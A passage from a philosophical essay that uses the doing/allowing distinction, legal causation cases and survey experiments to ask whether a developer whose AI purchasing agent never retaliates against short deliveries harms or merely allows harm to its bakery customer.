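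Suppose a driverless car is carrying a passenger and could protect the pedestrians by moving into the motorcycle's path, at some risk to the passenger. The passenger wouldn't have to do anything, but Woollard suggests that passengers have a claim not to be put at risk inside a vehicle used for someone else's benefit. On this view, a driver would be permitted to allow the harm to the pedestrians, whereas the driverless car is under a constraint against harming its passenger.

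Mira might make a similar complaint, because her developer restrains her agent partly to protect other people. But the car would carry its passenger into a collision, whereas her agent leaves her situation as it is and doesn't retaliate. So the comparison works only if the policy itself puts her in more danger, which depends on how wholesalers respond to it.

### Conventions that do not exist yet

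When a machine does something, the question of whose act it is may not even have an answer yet. Woollard observes in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* that people know how to judge the behaviour of ordinary cars, even if they can't state the principles. Self-driving cars are unfamiliar, and nobody's relation to one is quite the same as a driver's relation to an ordinary car.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing such a machine is. *The New Trolley Problem* discusses Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, who argue that autonomous machines lack consciousness, so cannot act for reasons, and are therefore closer to natural disasters than to people. Even so, the three find it hard to see why building a machine that will kill a particular person would be less wrong than killing that person yourself. Christian List argues that a driverless car can have beliefs and desires in the same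 sense as a company, and that engineers could in principle build one that is morally responsible. Sven Nyholm thinks that if people can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, we should see it as working under their supervision and hold them responsible much as we hold people responsible within a hierarchy.

Woollard concludes that we may need conventions about when someone counts as doing what a machine does. Moral rules that depend on such conventions would be no less real. We already treat drivers as doing what their cars do, and that may be partly a convention too. Some conventions would be worse than others, because they would have bad consequences or stretch the idea of an action too far.

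A convention could attribute what Mira's agent does to at least three parties: the developer, the agent itself, or Mira, since the agent deals in her name. Attributing it to Mira would mean that she let the wholesaler cheat her, which seems unfair if she never heard of the policy. But any of these choices would settle only whose omission it was.

A convention about what agents are for could make more difference. Suppose regulators allowed the sale only of purchasing agents that enforced their principals' contracts by every lawful means, and suppliers came to rely on this. An agent that did nothing about short deliveries would then go against what everyone took for granted, and on Woollard's account its inaction might count as part of the harmful sequence. A developer that sold such an agent could therefore be doing harm.

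### The lifeguard robot

A simpler case shows the flaw in the quick argument. Suppose a town buys a robot lifeguard whose designers built it never to enter deep water, because its motors could injure swimmers there. A swimmer gets a cramp in deep water, the robot stays in the shallows, and the swimmer drowns.

Building the robot and writing the rule about deep water were both acts. They are formation acts in Kavka's sense, and we can judge them separately from what the robot does later. The designers built a lifeguard that can save some people and not others, but they didn't drown the swimmer. If choosing not to make a machine prevent a harm always counted as doing that harm, a smoke alarm's maker who decided against adding a leak detector would be responsible for flooding people's kitchens.

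Deciding in advance doesn't turn an omission into an act either. If a lifeguard resolves at breakfast never to enter deep water, and keeps to this when a swimmer is drowning that afternoon, the lifeguard lets the swimmer drown, just as if they had decided on the spot. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* has a similar example of a rescue worker who drives past a man trapped in the path of a boulder. Woollard argues that the worker merely allows the man's death, even if they drive past several hours before the boulder starts to roll.

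A person can merely allow a harm even if the danger arises only after he stops helping. Quinn describes a man who usually refuels an elderly neighbour's furnace. One day he rushes off to save some friends, so the furnace runs out of fuel and the neighbour dies. The neighbour wasn't in danger when the man left, but the man still only allowed the death.

A lifeguard who had promised to save everyone, or whose employer had told swimmers that the whole pool was safe, would be more to blame. The robot's designers might also be at fault if they could easily have fitted safer motors. But neither point shows that the lifeguard or the designers drowned anyone, because people can also be responsible for harm they allow, such as the death of a houseplant they didn't water.

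The robot case leaves out an important effect of the agent's policy. The swimmer's cramp has nothing to do with how the robot works, but a wholesaler delivers less than was ordered because it has read about the policy. The cases would be alike if a murderer read the robot's manual and started pushing people into the deep end because he knew that the robot wouldn't follow them. The designers' choice would then affect whether anyone is in danger at all. That supports the fourth premise better than the mere fact that somebody wrote a program.

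### The developer's choice

Once we consider the wholesaler's reaction, the four accounts no longer agree. On Foot's account, the developer still does not do the harm, because the wholesaler starts the sequence that leaves Mira short and the developer doesn't keep it going. If the developer removed a willingness to retaliate that had been protecting her, it enabled the harm. Foot counts that as allowing harm too, though other philosophers disagree about cases where someone removes a barrier.

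Quinn's account is less favourable to the developer. Suppose the developer announces the policy and the wholesaler delivers short because of the announcement. The announcement is an action, and its role in the harm to Mira isn't limited to explaining why the developer failed to do something else. It is therefore the developer's most direct contribution to the harm, and Quinn's account implies that the developer does the harm, unless the wholesaler's own decision changes this.

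If the developer announces nothing, whether its work counts as an action depends on how we describe it. We could say that it trained an agent to let offences pass, which is an action, or that it never trained the agent to punish them, which is an omission. Quinn gives no principled way to choose between these descriptions. The first is more natural if the developer ran special training to remove a tendency to retaliate, and the second if the tendency never appeared and nobody tried to produce it.

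Bennett's account depends on which alternatives we count. Suppose the developer could have set the chance of cancelling after a short delivery anywhere between zero and 100%. Leaving accidents aside, any setting above 25% would have deterred the wholesaler, if the wholesaler knew about it. Most of the developer's options would then have protected Mira, so choosing zero counts as doing harm. But the developer could also have spent the year building a translation tool, or building nothing, and most of those options would not have protected her. If we include those options, the developer merely allows the loss.

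Bennett himself wouldn't consider this a great problem, because he thinks the distinction has no moral importance in itself. He thinks killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid. On his view, we should ask how hard it would have been for the developer to spare Mira the loss. Changing one setting would be easy, but producing an agent that retaliates only when it should would not be.

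On Woollard's account, the developer looks more like someone who does harm if it publishes the policy, because a chain of positive facts then leads from publication to Mira's loss. The wholesaler reads the policy, concludes that it can safely cheat, and puts fewer sacks on the lorry. If the wholesaler instead learns from experience that nothing happens after a short delivery, the developer looks more like someone who allows harm, because the chain then includes the agent's failure to respond, which is a negative fact.

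Wholesalers learn from the developer's announcement which customers are safe to cheat. The announcement also gives Mira a warning, so she can ask for a deposit or weigh her deliveries. A "no lifeguard" sign at a pool similarly gives swimmers a chance to stay away, and it doesn't drown anybody, so it may seem unfair to count openness against a developer. A developer could reduce the risk of cheating by warning its customers and giving them time to prepare before the policy takes effect.

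Even if a competitor would otherwise have sold Mira a gentle agent, that is a poor reason to say that the developer who sold it merely allowed her loss. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an assassin, Sassan, who shoots Victor while a second assassin waits to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan has plainly killed Victor, even though Victor would have died anyway. Similarly, whether a developer does harm cannot depend only on whether a rival was ready to do the same, though the rival's readiness may affect how much worse off the sale leaves Mira.

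Tracing losses back to earlier acts could also make almost anything we do count as doing harm, since almost any act may eventually lead to harm that nobody can foresee. Mogensen and MacAskill argue that if doing harm is especially hard to justify, we seem to have reason to do as little as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charlotte Franziska Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when the behaviour increases somebody's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. This would excuse a developer whose agent ruined a supplier through a freak chain of events, but not one that announced a refusal to retaliate when it had good reason to expect that some wholesalers would take advantage of it.

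So timing matters to the fourth premise because an early, public decision gives wholesalers time to adjust. Deciding early doesn't turn the agent's omission into an act, and on all four accounts the agent allows the loss. On Quinn's and Woollard's accounts, there is a serious case that a developer who publicised the policy did harm rather than allowed it, provided that the wholesaler's own choice doesn't break the connection between the publicity and the loss.

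### If the developer finds out later

Suppose the developer released the policy in January without expecting any trouble. In June, customers report that suppliers are delivering less than was ordered and that the policy is the reason. The developer reads the reports and changes nothing. In June it has only failed to act, but what it has failed to change is a policy it released itself.

Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm. In Jason Hanna's example, someone puts poison in a teapot in the morning. The victim always drinks from it in the afternoon and will die unless the poisoner gives a warning. By keeping quiet in the afternoon, the poisoner fails to prevent the morning's act from becoming a killing, but doesn't commit a second one.

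In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh explains why this case is hard to classify. Suppose the poisoner can either warn the victim or save two strangers from drowning, but not both. Most people think the poisoner should warn the victim, although normally one should save two people rather than one. So it seems worse to let oneself do harm than merely to allow harm. Ingmar Persson calls this the self-other divide.

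Suppose two people are about to drink tea that someone has poisoned, and the poisoner can reach them in time only by driving over an innocent stranger trapped on the road. Most people think driving over the stranger would be wrong, even though it would keep the poisoner from killing two people. This suggests that what we do now matters more than what we did earlier, an idea Persson calls the present-self focus. Letting oneself do harm seems harder to justify than allowing harm but easier than doing it.

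Persson finds both ideas hard to defend. He sees no reason why the present moment should have special importance, and he suspects it is self-indulgent to care more about one's own wrongs than about everybody else's. Unruh thinks it is best to treat these as unusual cases of allowing harm, and to explain separately why our own part in causing the danger matters.

The idea can apply to a company. Unruh gives the example of a government that pays for coal-fired power stations and has a chance to limit the damage 50 years later. Its members will have changed, but it is still, in a sense, the same government. Similarly, replacing all of a developer's staff between January and June would not clear the developer of what it did in January. It also doesn't matter much whether the developer foresaw the trouble. Unruh observes that the poisoner should warn the victim regardless of whether the poison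 was meant to kill, got into the pot through carelessness, or was put there because nowhere else was safe to hide it from somebody worse.

The developer should therefore give some priority to fixing its own policy. Suppose its engineers have time for only one project. They can fix the policy that lets suppliers exploit the agents of 20 bakeries, which would save those bakeries $28,000 a season, or they can release a free tool that would save other bakeries $40,000 in losses from a fraud the developer had no part in. The teapot case suggests that they should help their own customers first, provided that the January release was like poisoning the pot.

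If the release was more like building the lifeguard robot, the developer only allowed harm in January and is still only allowing it in June. Finding out makes the developer more blameworthy, but it can't turn harm the developer earlier allowed into harm the developer did. So if the fourth premise is false of the original release, the later omission can't make it true.

The cases also suggest trying harmless remedies first. In the teapot case, a warning is enough. The developer can likewise tell its customers what is happening, so that they can weigh deliveries or ask for deposits. If it made the agents retaliate again, they would sometimes punish honest wholesalers for accidental shortages. The developer would then be harming innocent people to undo its earlier mistake, as the poisoner would by driving over the stranger.

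Hanna and Unruh discuss a more complicated case, in which a woman has put five people in danger. She presses a button that will save them but kill somebody else, and she can still press a second button that cancels the first. Hanna thinks people who accept the distinction between doing and allowing would tell her to cancel it, because pressing the first button was wrong. Unruh replies that cancelling it would put the five back in danger. A developer that switches between harsh and gentle agents faces a milder version of this problem, because each change exposes a different group of people.

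Unruh then adds a third button, which the woman can press in advance to disable the second one. If people ought to reverse their wrong decisions, it seems they also ought not to make those decisions irreversible. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can change the policy later, but one that has let customers download the model cannot make them replace their copies, so it has more reason to test how suppliers will respond before releasing the model.

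Unlike the poisoner, who has only one teapot, a developer keeps selling agents. For agents already at work in June, leaving the no-retaliation policy unchanged is an omission. But when a new bakery signs up in July, the developer supplies an agent knowing what will probably happen. That is more like pouring another cup from the poisoned pot than failing to warn someone who already has one.

A developer's reasons for leaving the policy in place may matter too. In Quinn's train case, it mattered whether the passenger would have minded if somebody else had stopped the train. A developer that lets businesses switch the restriction off is not insisting on it, and a bakery that knows about the setting can decide for itself. A developer that forbids businesses to change it, knowing what they lose by it, is more like the passenger who is determined to carry on, though it still doesn't want anyone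 to be cheated.

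## Whether the power to deter is a protection that the designer removes

The fourth premise is most plausible when Mira's developer resembles a town that demolishes its sea wall. Such a town seems to have done more than fail to keep the water out, even if the same houses would have flooded had it never built a wall. If wholesalers used to deliver in full because Mira's agent was willing to cancel the promotion, that willingness protected her from the loss, and the policy of never retaliating removed that protection.

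Foot would still call this allowing harm, but the philosophers who reject her view of removing barriers also disagree with one another.

### Nets, respirators and a cancelled gift

Jeff McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), examines cases in which people withdraw aid or protection. In one, someone jumps from the top of a burning building. A firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath and hurries off to help elsewhere. The jumper's enemy then takes the net away, and the jumper dies. The enemy clearly seems to have killed the jumper. In another version, the firefighter moves the net to a different building, where other people need it. The jumper still dies, but the firefighter seems only to have let it happen.

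The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two more cases that look like allowing harm, even though someone acts in each. In the first, your accountant has full authority over your money and, because of a misunderstanding, is about to sign away 10% of your income to save lives in a poor village. You phone to stop the payment, and the villagers die. In the second, a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it. The doctor disconnects the first patient to save the five.

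But removing a barrier can also clearly be killing. Someone who pulls the lever on a gallows kills an innocent man by removing the trapdoor that was holding him up. Jonathan Schaffer points out that pulling the trigger of many guns also fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier.

### Four views of removing a barrier

Quinn and Bennett treat every removal of a barrier as doing harm, because the harm results from something the person does. This fits the case of the enemy with the net, but it also implies that you kill the villagers by making a telephone call. According to *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Quinn recognised this difficulty and suggested that his account might need "special amendments" for withdrawals of aid, but never explained them.

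Samuel Rickless follows Foot in treating these cases as allowing harm. He thinks the enemy looks like a killer only because of his malice, and that without it the act would be morally equivalent to letting someone die. He explains the gallows case differently, saying that nothing threatened the man until somebody pulled the lever, so pulling it starts a harmful sequence instead of clearing the way for one.

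Woollard answers the point about malice with two cases in which the motive is the same. A man needs a net to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped in another burning building. He merely refuses to let a stranger use his net if he takes it from under the stranger, but he does harm if the net he takes belongs to the stranger. Woollard concedes that if he took back his own net only to keep its expensive frame from the heat, many people would call it murder. She explains this by saying that the difference between acting and failing to act also matters morally, so allowing a death by doing something can be worse than allowing it by doing nothing.

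McMahan and Woollard therefore think that removing a barrier sometimes counts as doing harm and sometimes as allowing it. Other philosophers put removals in a category of their own but disagree about how serious these are. Matthew Hanser calls them "preventing people from being saved" and thinks they are morally like allowing harm, unless what the victim needed didn't belong to the remover. Timothy Hall calls them "denials of resources" and thinks their moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call them "enabling harm" and argue that people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it.

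### McMahan's three questions

According to McMahan, removing a protection counts as allowing harm if the remover provided it and it either needed more from them or had not yet begun to work. Otherwise, removing it counts as doing harm. So the firefighter allows the death, because they provided the net and it hadn't yet caught anyone. The enemy does harm by removing a net that somebody else provided. McMahan treats someone acting on the provider's behalf, such as a second firefighter from the same crew, like the provider.

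Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), object that this test depends on a moral judgment. McMahan says that a life-support machine may not count as self-sustaining, even if nobody has to do anything to keep it going, because it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider". But saying that resources properly belong to someone means that the owner may use them as they choose. Persson and Savulescu suspect that McMahan counts switching off the machine as letting the patient die because the owner was entitled to switch it off. If so, it would be circular to argue that switching it off was permissible because it only let the patient die.

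One of their examples applies McMahan's test to fish. By that test, an owner who takes home-bred fish out of an aquarium lets them die, while someone who takes fish out of the sea kills them. If one sea fish had slipped into the aquarium, an owner who emptied it would kill that fish and let the others die.

Persson and Savulescu prefer a test that doesn't refer to ownership. Roughly, you let something happen only if it would have happened anyway had you made no decision about it. Withdrawing life support that is already working therefore always causes the death, though they add that it is usually the disease that kills. The dispute continues, and BioEdge's *Life sustaining treatment 1*, from May 2026, reports that the health-law lecturer Andrew McGee thinks withdrawing treatment causes the patient's death but still lets the patient die.

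McMahan also doubts that the distinction matters much. If someone could save two people by killing one, he finds it hard to believe that how they act on that single occasion matters more than the whole of the extra life that would be lost. But his three questions remain useful even to someone who rejects his test, because they help distinguish the ways Mira might lose her protection.

### Three versions of Mira's case

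A net does nothing until somebody lands in it, but a known willingness to cancel the promotion is at work whenever the wholesaler decides to send every sack. This difference counts against developers, because any deterrent Mira had was already operating. The remaining questions are who provided it and whether it needed anything more from them.

Suppose every wholesaler in town knew Mira's buyer, Rosa, for cancelling promotions over missing flour. Mira gives Rosa a different job and hands the buying to an agent that never retaliates. Mira's wholesaler hears about the change and starts delivering less than she ordered.

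The developer did not provide the protection that Rosa gave, which counts against it on McMahan's test. But the developer didn't remove Rosa from the job. If Mira knew about the policy, she removed her own protection, and the developer only sold her the replacement. If the developer misled Mira by telling her that the agent would be as tough as Rosa, however, the developer is responsible for removing that protection. Similarly, if the enemy at the burning building told the firefighter that everyone had already come down by the stairs, and the firefighter took the net away, the enemy would be responsible for removing it despite never touching it.

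Now suppose that Mira has just opened her bakery and has used the agent from the start. Wholesalers know from experience that new bakeries put up with short deliveries, so they would have cheated her whichever agent she bought, at least until it showed that it would retaliate. The developer has sold her an agent that lacks a useful feature, but it has not removed any protection she already had, so it has only allowed the loss.

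But a newcomer may have more protection than she realises if wholesalers can't tell agents apart and enough other bakeries retaliate. Announcing that Mira's agent never cancels would remove that protection. Because the protection came from the other bakeries, not the developer, the announcement would count as doing harm under McMahan's test.

In the third version, Mira's agent has been cancelling promotions in response to short deliveries for two years, and an update stops it. The developer removes the barrier, but it also provided at least part of it. On McMahan's test, the result depends on whether the protection needed the developer's continued help. If the agent runs on the developer's computers, the developer resembles the doctor with the respirator. If Mira downloaded the agent and runs it herself, it would have gone on cancelling without the developer's help, so sending the update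 is more like taking back a net that one gave away two years ago.

Even an agent on the developer's computers is not quite like the respirator. The doctor needs the respirator for other patients, but the update frees almost nothing for anyone else, because an agent that cancels promotions uses hardly any more computing than one that doesn't. The developer might reply that it was risking lawsuits for Mira's benefit by running an agent that punishes people.

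McMahan's test applies only to the withdrawal itself. If someone infects a person with a deadly disease, keeps them alive and then withdraws the aid, McMahan thinks the withdrawal only lets the person die, but the infection becomes a killing, like the poisoning in the teapot case. Likewise, a developer's announcement may do harm even if ending retaliation only allows harm.

Leaving aside the wholesaler's own choice, the different views imply the following about the developer:

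| View | Agent replaces Rosa after the developer misled Mira | Mira is new, and wholesalers would cheat her anyway | Update ends the agent's retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All removals are doings (Quinn, Bennett) | Doing, because misleading her was an act that brought the barrier down | Allowing, because there was no barrier | Doing, because releasing the update was an act |
| All removals are allowings (Rickless) | Allowing, because the developer only cleared the way for the wholesaler | Allowing | Allowing, unless the update is like the gallows |
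| Some of each (McMahan) | Doing, because the developer did not provide the barrier | Allowing | Allowing if the agent needs the developer's computers, doing if it runs by itself |
| Some of each (Woollard) | Doing, because the barrier was Mira's | Allowing | Doing if Mira had a claim to the barrier, allowing if not |
| Third category (Hanser, Hall, Barry and Øverland) | Enabling or its equivalent | Allowing | Enabling or its equivalent |

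If Mira knew about the policy when she replaced Rosa, she removed the barrier herself and has little complaint against the developer on any of these views.

Rickless's view is difficult to apply to the update. He says that nothing threatened the man on the gallows until somebody pulled the lever, and similarly, the wholesaler wasn't planning to cheat Mira before the update. Gravity was always pulling on the man, yet Rickless thinks that the lever started something new, so the update could count as starting something new even if the wholesaler's greed was always a threat that the deterrent held back. To treat the update differently, he would have to find a relevant difference, perhaps that the wholesaler can choose what to do and gravity can't.

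The third category has its own difficulty. Barry and Øverland say that someone enables harm if their action is relevant to it but no complete causal process connects the two. In their simple cases, such a process involves the transfer or release of physical energy. A deterrent consists of beliefs about what an agent will do, and Barry and Øverland don't try to extend their analysis to such cases. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, points out that a registrar's declaration that a couple are married, an online bank transfer and a new law can all belong to an unbroken sequence of events. The developer's announcement, the wholesaler's decision and the missing sacks might form one too, in which case the developer would be doing harm rather than enabling it.

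### Who owns a reputation for retaliating

Woollard thinks that whether removing a barrier does harm or only allows it depends on whose barrier it is. In her example, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped on a slope, and a parked car would stop it. Bob drives the car away, and the boulder crushes Victor. Bob does harm if the car is Victor's, but only allows harm if the car is his own. Woollard also thinks that if a snake has bitten Bob and he must reach a hospital at once, he may take his own car but not Victor's.

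Nobody can own a reputation the way Victor owns a car, because a reputation consists of what other people believe. The wholesaler does Mira no wrong if it stops fearing her agent. But Woollard doesn't require ownership. Blair (2015) explains in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* that it is enough for the victim to have a claim to the barrier that isn't based merely on needing it.

Mira has some basis for such a claim. The promotion that the agent threatened to end was partly hers, and each cancellation cost her $500. If it took two cancellations to convince the wholesaler that the agent was serious, she spent $1,000 building its reputation. The developer supplied only the willingness to cancel. Unlike the firefighter's net, the deterrent is therefore a joint product, so McMahan's question about who provided the protection has no simple answer.

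A shopkeeper in rented premises may spend years attracting customers to that address, but the landlord can still decline to renew the lease. Most people would object much more if the landlord changed the locks before the lease ended. Similarly, a bakery that has paid for a year of an agent that retaliates has a claim to that agent until the year is over. If the developer ends retaliation during that year, it takes away something the bakery has paid for, whereas if it waits until the contract runs out, it merely stops supplying it.

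This means that a single update, released to everyone at once, could harm bakeries halfway through a contract and merely allow harm to those on a free trial. Persson and Savulescu would presumably find this as strange as the case of the fish. It seems less strange to me that a developer owes more to paying customers, but that is a judgment about rights, and they think such judgments have no place in deciding whether someone causes a harm or lets it happen.

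Mira still has some power to deter after delegating the buying. She can cancel the promotion herself, and a wholesaler who knows that she checks the delivery notes may go on sending every sack. But she uses an agent so that she doesn't have to deal with deliveries, and the wholesaler can guess that she isn't watching closely. Delegating has weakened her deterrent, but it still belongs to her and not to the developer, just as a car left with a neighbour still belongs to its owner, even though it is harder to use. Her claim to it is weaker if the terms of service let the developer change the agent's behaviour at any time, whether or not accepting those terms amounts to consenting to the loss.

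Woollard raises a similar question about trade agreements between rich and poor countries, which may remove a barrier that was protecting poor people. The rich countries' conduct looks more like doing harm if poor people had a claim to the barrier beyond their need for it, and more like allowing harm if the barrier belonged to the rich countries.

Woollard's account also gives weight to what people normally take for granted, and Blair doubts that it should. In one case, a woman fed up with car thieves removes her car's brake cable, and a thief crashes and dies. On Woollard's account, the missing cable can be part of the harmful sequence because people expect cars to have one. This implies that the woman would merely allow the death if everybody in her neighbourhood removed their brake cables, which Blair finds implausible. The same worry arises if every developer stops its agents from retaliating.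 Wholesalers would soon take this for granted, but it is hard to see why a practice should stop counting as doing harm just because it has become common.

### Worse off than in which situation?

Whether Mira has lost anything depends on the baseline, the situation with which we compare her present one. Suppose that her agent no longer retaliates and short deliveries cost her $1,500 a season, but the agent also saves her $2,000 worth of work. If the rival agents do the same work for the same price, the comparisons come out as follows:

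| Baseline | Mira's costs per season in that situation | Her position now |
|---|---|---|
| Her past, when the agent retaliated | $100 | $1,400 worse |
| No agent, and wholesalers know that she never cancels | $3,500 | $2,000 better |
| No agent, and wholesalers know that she always cancels | $2,100 | $600 better |
| A rival agent that never retaliates | $1,500 | The same |
| A rival agent that retaliates | $100 | $1,400 worse |
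| The full deliveries her contract entitles her to | $0 | $1,500 worse |

Under the last comparison, Mira has a claim against the wholesaler, who owes her the flour. What the developer owed her depends on what it promised. If it advertised an agent that would punish cheats, she is $1,400 worse off than she should be, but if it promised only an agent that would place orders and check invoices, she has received everything she paid for.

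Frances Kamm argues that an intervention should be compared with what would have happened without it, unless a second cause would have produced the same harm anyway. If an update stops Mira's agent from retaliating, the right comparison is with her past, because the agent would otherwise have gone on retaliating, and so the developer has made her worse off. If the agent never retaliated, the comparison is with having no agent at all, and its release may have left her better off. Kamm's exception applies to second causes such as a rival agent that also never retaliates.

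According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colombo objects that Kamm's answer works only for someone who already accepts a particular account of doing and allowing. This matters for the update because keeping an old model running takes work, and developers often retire old models. If Mira's developer would otherwise have switched the old agent off, it isn't obvious whether not intervening means keeping that agent running or letting it be shut down.

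Kamm also thinks that some ways of doing harm are no worse than allowing it. When we let someone die, they lose only what they would have had through our help, and saving them would have imposed on us. Kamm thinks a killing that shares both features is morally equivalent to letting die. If Mira's deterrent depended on the developer providing computers and bearing legal risk, she lost something she had only through the developer's continuing help. The update might then be no harder to justify than a refusal to help, even if it counts as doing harm. This defence isn't available to a developer that tricked Mira into replacing Rosa.

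Developers can also manipulate the choice of baseline. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When one plan would save 200 for certain and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain plan. When the same plans were described by how many would die, only 22% chose it. A developer could describe the same product as an agent with retaliation removed or as an agent without optional enforcement, and customers might see a loss only in the first description.

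Some critics take such results to show that the distinction between doing and allowing is just a reaction to whether we see something as a loss. Kamm replies with a case in which everyone faces a loss. Poisonous snakes will soon reach a town, and you are driving five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom. You can get there in time only by running over a healthy person who is blocking the road. Doing so still seems wrong. We can use the baseline to measure how much Mira has lost, but we can't use it alone to determine who inflicted the loss.

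### How people classify the removal of a barrier

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014), tested whether people see removing a barrier as a distinct kind of conduct. They ran three online experiments with 240 participants each. Every participant read one short story in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures a man called Tom. In some versions, John pushes the cart. In others, he removes a rock that would have stopped it, or fails to put a rock in its way. John either knows that Tom will be hurt and could avoid it at no cost, or has no way of knowing. (A further set of stories, in which John puts down a rock that stops Tom from escaping, gave broadly similar results to those about removing one.)

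Participants in the first experiment chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". The second experiment added "enabling harm" as an option. In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| John's conduct | Chose "doing" from two options | Chose "enabling" from three options | Agreement that John should compensate Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart, knowing the danger | 83% | 13% | 6.17 |
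| Pushes the cart, not knowing | 57% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Removes the rock, knowing the danger | 63% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Removes the rock, not knowing | 20% | 63% | 2.50 |
| Fails to stop the cart, knowing the danger | 10% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Fails to stop the cart, not knowing | 7% | 17% | 2.63 |

Participants' answers about removing the rock fell between their answers about the other two cases when they had only two options, and "enabling" was their most common answer when they had three. But when John knew the danger, "enabling" was only one response ahead of "doing". More than half of the participants also chose "enabling" when John innocently pushed the cart, which philosophers regard as a clear case of doing harm. Some people may have used the word to describe an accident more mildly, which weakens the evidence for a separate category.

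The compensation ratings are more relevant to Mira. When John removed the rock knowingly, participants treated him much as if he had pushed the cart, but when he removed it innocently, they treated him much as if he had stood by. This suggests that people would expect more compensation from a developer that knew wholesalers would take advantage of its update than from one that had no way of knowing. Neither version fits a typical developer exactly, though. John would have lost nothing by leaving the rock alone, whereas a developer has reasons for its policy, and wholesalers, unlike the cart, choose what they do.

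These results also show that blame affects how people classify an act. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*, found that people are more likely to see morally bad behaviour as doing than as allowing. *Moral Evaluations of Organ Transplantation Influence Judgments of Death and Causation* reports a similar effect. Participants read one of two versions of a story in which surgeons remove organs from a patient in an irreversible coma. The physical facts were the same in both, but participants were more likely to say that the surgery did not cause the patient's death when the story presented it as morally good.

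Not all the evidence supports this. Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues, in *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, found that a person's intentions influenced whether people thought an act was wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects influenced whether they called it a killing. So people don't always classify an act by how wrong they think it is, nor do they seem to decide how wrong it is by classifying it first.

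This creates a problem for the argument about Mira. If people classify the developer as doing harm because they already disapprove of it, they can't use that classification to support their disapproval. One way to check for this is to keep the motive the same, as Woollard does with the two nets. Suppose two developers both want to protect honest wholesalers from mistaken punishment. One ends retaliation halfway through contracts that bakeries have paid for, while the other sells new bakeries an agent that never retaliated. If only the first seems to have done something to its customers, disapproval of its motive can't be the reason.

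## Whether the counterparty's own choice shifts the responsibility

So far, the verdicts on Mira's developer have left out the wholesaler's own decision. The wholesaler read about the policy, chose to keep back some of the flour and gained $1,000. Nobody forced or deceived it. The fifth premise is that this choice doesn't break the link between the developer's policy and Mira's loss. The natural objection is that it does, and that the wholesaler alone is responsible for the loss.

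Courts face the same question whenever one person's carelessness gives another a chance to do wrong. Their decisions can't settle the moral question, but they show how judges treat the objection in real cases.

### When a free choice breaks the link

Judges usually look at causation in two stages. They first ask whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If the wholesaler cheats only because of the policy, Mira's loss would not have happened without it. They then ask whether some later event relieves the defendant of responsibility. In an influential 1959 book, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that judges at this second stage rely on ordinary ideas about causes, in which voluntary human acts have a special place.

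*Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) sets out Hart and Honoré's principle that a free, deliberate and informed act by somebody who means to exploit a situation breaks the causal link with whatever created the situation, even if the act was natural and probable. Suppose one person throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. The flames are about to go out when a second person pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that the second person caused the fire. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, they would trace the fire back to the first person. When psychologists later tested versions of this story, participants gave more causal importance to a person who fanned the flames than to the wind.

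The wholesaler looks like the person with the petrol. People may also single it out because it broke a rule by breaching its contract, whereas a developer that never promised retaliation may have broken no rule. Summers describes an experiment by Knobe and Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her without one when she needs it. Only the assistants are allowed to take pens. Participants rated their agreement that each person caused the problem on a scale from −3 to +3, and the average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant.

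English courts have sometimes applied the principle strictly. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article critical of Hart and Honoré, discusses a House of Lords decision about a drug user who injected himself. The Lords said that a defendant does not cause an informed adult of sound mind to do something the adult has freely decided to do. By that standard, the wholesaler's decision would clear the developer.

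### The unlocked door

But judges make an exception when the defendant's job was to guard against the very act that followed. The standard example is *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), whose facts appear in the Court of Appeal's *Rushbond PLC v The JS Design Partnership LLP* (2021). A decorator working alone in a house went out to get wallpaper without locking the door, and a thief walked in and stole some valuables. The decorator had to pay for them. The thief chose freely, but the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out, so a theft could hardly excuse the failure to lock it.

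The judge in that case based the decorator's duty on his contract. Two Law Lords later suggested that a guest who had no contract with the decorator might also have recovered the loss of property left in the house.

*Rushbond* concerned an architect who visited an empty cinema in Leeds and left a side door unlocked for about an hour. The owner claimed about £6.5 million, saying that an intruder got in during the visit and started a fire. The Court of Appeal decided only that the claim was arguable and should not have been struck out. It reasoned that the architect had arguably made things worse by leaving a secure building insecure. It contrasted this with a case in which thieves entered a council's badly secured premises and broke through the wall into a neighbour's basement storeroom. The council had done nothing and was not liable.

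A developer that ends retaliation in an agent already handling Mira's orders resembles the architect, because it makes her less secure while working on her affairs. One that sells her an agent which never retaliated, and makes no announcement, is closer to the council, though Mira is its customer and not its neighbour. A developer that promised to protect her deliveries would be in the decorator's position. (Agents' legal duties to their principals may add to what it owes her.)

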